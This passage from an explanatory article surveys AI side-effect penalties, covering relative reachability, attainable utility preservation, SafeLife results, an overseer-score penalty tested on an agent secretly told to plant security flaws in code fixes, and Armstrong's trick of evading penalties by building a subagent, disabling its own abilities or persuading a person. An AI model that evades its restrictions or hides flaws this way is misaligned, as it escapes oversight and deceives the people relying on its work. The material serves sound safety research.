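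In the last row the robot can control those details, which weakens the penalty with random goals even more than the finer description alone does. The robot can find a microstate that scores almost 1 whether or not the vase is intact. With one goal per end state, as in relative reachability, finer control restores the original value of 0.5.

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's total attainable utility, but this hardly helps with random goals, because that total averages between 0.5 and 1 per goal in every row. They also suggested dividing by the penalty for some mild action, which works better. If the mild action removes 1% of the end states, the penalty for removing half of them is 98 to 99 times as large, whether n is 100 or a million.

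This repair works only if the finer model splits every outcome into the same number of microstates, and it may not. A broken vase can lie on the floor in far more ways than an intact one can stand on a shelf. If there are 10,000 microstates with the vase intact and a million with it broken, a robot with full control loses only about 1% of its end states by breaking it. The measure then counts breaking the vase as no worse than the mild action.

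These figures assume that the robot plans perfectly, that only the end state counts, and that similar states have unrelated scores. Realistic goals give similar scores to similar states, so splitting a state into thousands of near-copies adds few new options and weakens the penalty much less. Splitting does not affect a goal that refers only to the vase, as the last column shows. But the designers then have to decide which things deserve a goal, just as they would have to decide which variables to list. Krakovna suggested goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, and thought that choosing them would probably be easier than teaching an AI human values in full.

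Finer control causes another problem for penalties on lost options, even with well-chosen goals, because the AI's own options can stop being a good proxy for ours. Suppose the robot learns to rebuild a shattered vase in ten steps. With γ at 0.99, the relative reachability penalty for breaking it falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, although the vase's owner still can't repair it. Naiff and Goel made the general point that a powerful enough agent can change the world a great deal and still be able to achieve its goals.

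### Experiments in grids

The first experiments used small grids with dozens of states. Turner and colleagues compared several agents on five levels, each designed to test for one kind of mistake. Their main agent had a perfect model of the grid and looked nine steps ahead. By default, it had 30 auxiliary goals, which assigned random scores to states, and a scaling factor of 0.67.

| Task | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
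|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a crate without wedging it in a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reach the goal without bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Leave the off-switch working | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase and don't put it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Let a moving pallet reach a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability failed with the off-switch because it counts only decreases in reachability. It failed with the vase because it used the baseline in which the agent never acts, which creates the incentive for offsetting. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five levels if it also counted increases and compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. The table is therefore evidence for those two design choices, not for using goals instead of states.

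Their agent also needed to look more than one step ahead. A version that looked only one step ahead when comparing disabling the off-switch with waiting chose to disable it. If it waited one step, it could still disable the switch on the next, so both choices left it with almost the same attainable utilities.

Five random goals were enough for good results on these levels. That supports Turner's idea that an agent's prospects on different goals rise and fall together, but the grids were too small to test Krakovna's objection. In the calculation for random goals, going from 20 end states to 10 still gives a loss of 0.04, which an agent can easily notice.

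### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves around the grid, building or removing patterns for reward, and a careless step can set off a chain of changes far away. The paper states that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

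Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks with billions of possible states. Random scores for every state would have been too hard to learn, so they used a compressed description instead:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw, a window of 25 by 25 cells.
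2. A neural network learned to compress each view into a single number from which it could roughly reconstruct the view.
3. That number became the only auxiliary goal, and for a million steps a second network learned how high a total the agent could achieve on it.
4. The agent trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps (somewhat more on one task), with a penalty for changing that attainable total.

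The compression is a coarse-graining, since it maps billions of states to one number. The network was given no information about which cells mattered. The side-effect score measured how far the final pattern of green cells differed from the pattern that would have evolved without the agent, and neither the task reward nor the auxiliary goal was explicitly defined in terms of green cells.

| Task | Side effects compared with the same agent without a penalty | Reward compared with the same agent without a penalty |
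|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About equal |

Turner and colleagues also tested a simple penalty on the number of cells that differed from the start. In the two static tasks where attainable utility preservation did worst, the agent with the simple penalty caused fewer side effects but earned less reward. Little changed in these tasks unless the agent changed it, so the number of changed cells was a good measure of damage. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the simple penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. The advantage of measuring options was therefore clearest when the world changed on its own.

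The researchers tried compressed descriptions of 4, 16 and 64 numbers, and longer descriptions usually led to more side effects. They attributed this to longer descriptions giving goals that were harder to learn, which is a different problem from the averaging in the calculation above. A random compression that involved no learning roughly halved side effects in the task with random cells but did little in the other three. The choice of coarse-graining therefore affected the results even though no person had picked the variables.

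The damage in SafeLife happened in the same grid that the agent moved through. Turner later wrote that he expected more trouble with distant effects, such as those on the other side of the world, because they may not change what the agent itself can achieve. This is a serious limitation for an AI that acts through the internet.

### Overseers instead of goals

Later work has moved from grids to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for an action and a₀ is a cautious default action, the penalty is

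R = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The overseers can be smaller language models, and they don't have to agree on what is good. The scaling factor μ rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one, so the long-run rate of harm approaches a target the user sets.

In one experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three candidate fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. Ten overseers based on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each candidate after seeing it with four random files from the project. Without a penalty, 55% of the chosen fixes contained a planted flaw and 29% solved the problem. With a penalty and a target of 5%, 5.0% contained a planted flaw and 14.3% solved the problem. Always choosing the least thorough fix, which never contained a planted flaw, solved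 12.0% of the problems.

The method did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a target of 10%, it cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell only from 54 to 49.

This penalty doesn't depend on the ontology of the agent it restrains, because the overseers score the proposed actions themselves. It does depend on what the overseers notice. If they give a harmful action almost the same score as the default, μ has to be very large before the agent avoids it. According to the paper, the method is also less suitable for very rare catastrophes, because it can adjust only after harm is observed.

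Other work concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Turner and colleagues tested for this in a single small grid, whereas *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is about agents that can be proved corrigible.

### Building a second agent

A penalty on what an agent can achieve applies only to that agent. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how an agent could exploit this. In its grid world example, an agent earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, so the agent incurs a penalty whenever it becomes more or less able to do that. The parts for a second robot are nearby.

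Suppose the attainable score is 0.9ᵈ, where d is the agent's distance from the red button. If the agent moves from eight steps away to one, this score rises from 0.43 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.47. If the agent stays put and sends the second robot to that spot, the agent's distance is still eight and the penalty is 0. The second robot can then go on to the blue button by a shortcut that the agent has to avoid.

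Building the second robot need not add to the penalty either. The agent can program it to keep the agent's chances of reaching the red button exactly as they were if the agent heads there, and otherwise to do anything. If the baseline is inaction from now on, the agent can then do nothing for ever, and its penalty is zero at every step. Since the agent never heads for the button, the second robot is unrestricted.

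The baseline in which the agent never acts is harder to evade, because the second robot still can't press the red button without adding to the penalty. But it can move freely nearby. Armstrong described this as a weaker restriction, because the penalty no longer limits the power to change something, only the change itself.

The trick gets around limits on gaining power but not limits on losing it. If the agent gives its legs to the second robot and can no longer command that robot, it loses the ability to reach the red button and is penalised for that. Armstrong concluded that the objection is a bigger problem for attainable utility preservation, which is meant to stop agents gaining power, than for relative reachability, which penalises only losses.

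The agent could also lower its penalty without a second robot. If it disabled its own ability to turn, it could no longer reach the red button, so it could walk straight past it. Naiff and Goel added that the agent could persuade a person to act for it. In each case, the agent lowers its penalty by changing what it could do itself, while the world changes as much as before.

A commenter on Armstrong's essay compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and suspected that a reliable measure would need to include many details of the agent's surroundings. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures had already scaled to complex environments. But the side-effect score in SafeLife covered only green cells, so those results provide little evidence about agents that build other agents.

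A penalty over world states doesn't have this loophole. If the list of variables includes the brightness at the South Pole, a change in brightness counts the same whether the AI, a second robot or a hired electrician causes it. The penalty covers anything the AI expects its creation to do to the listed variables. Naiff and Goel noted that an AI that gains power can still do more damage within such a penalty, but they thought this would weaken Armstrong and Levinstein's long list less than it weakens relative reachability.
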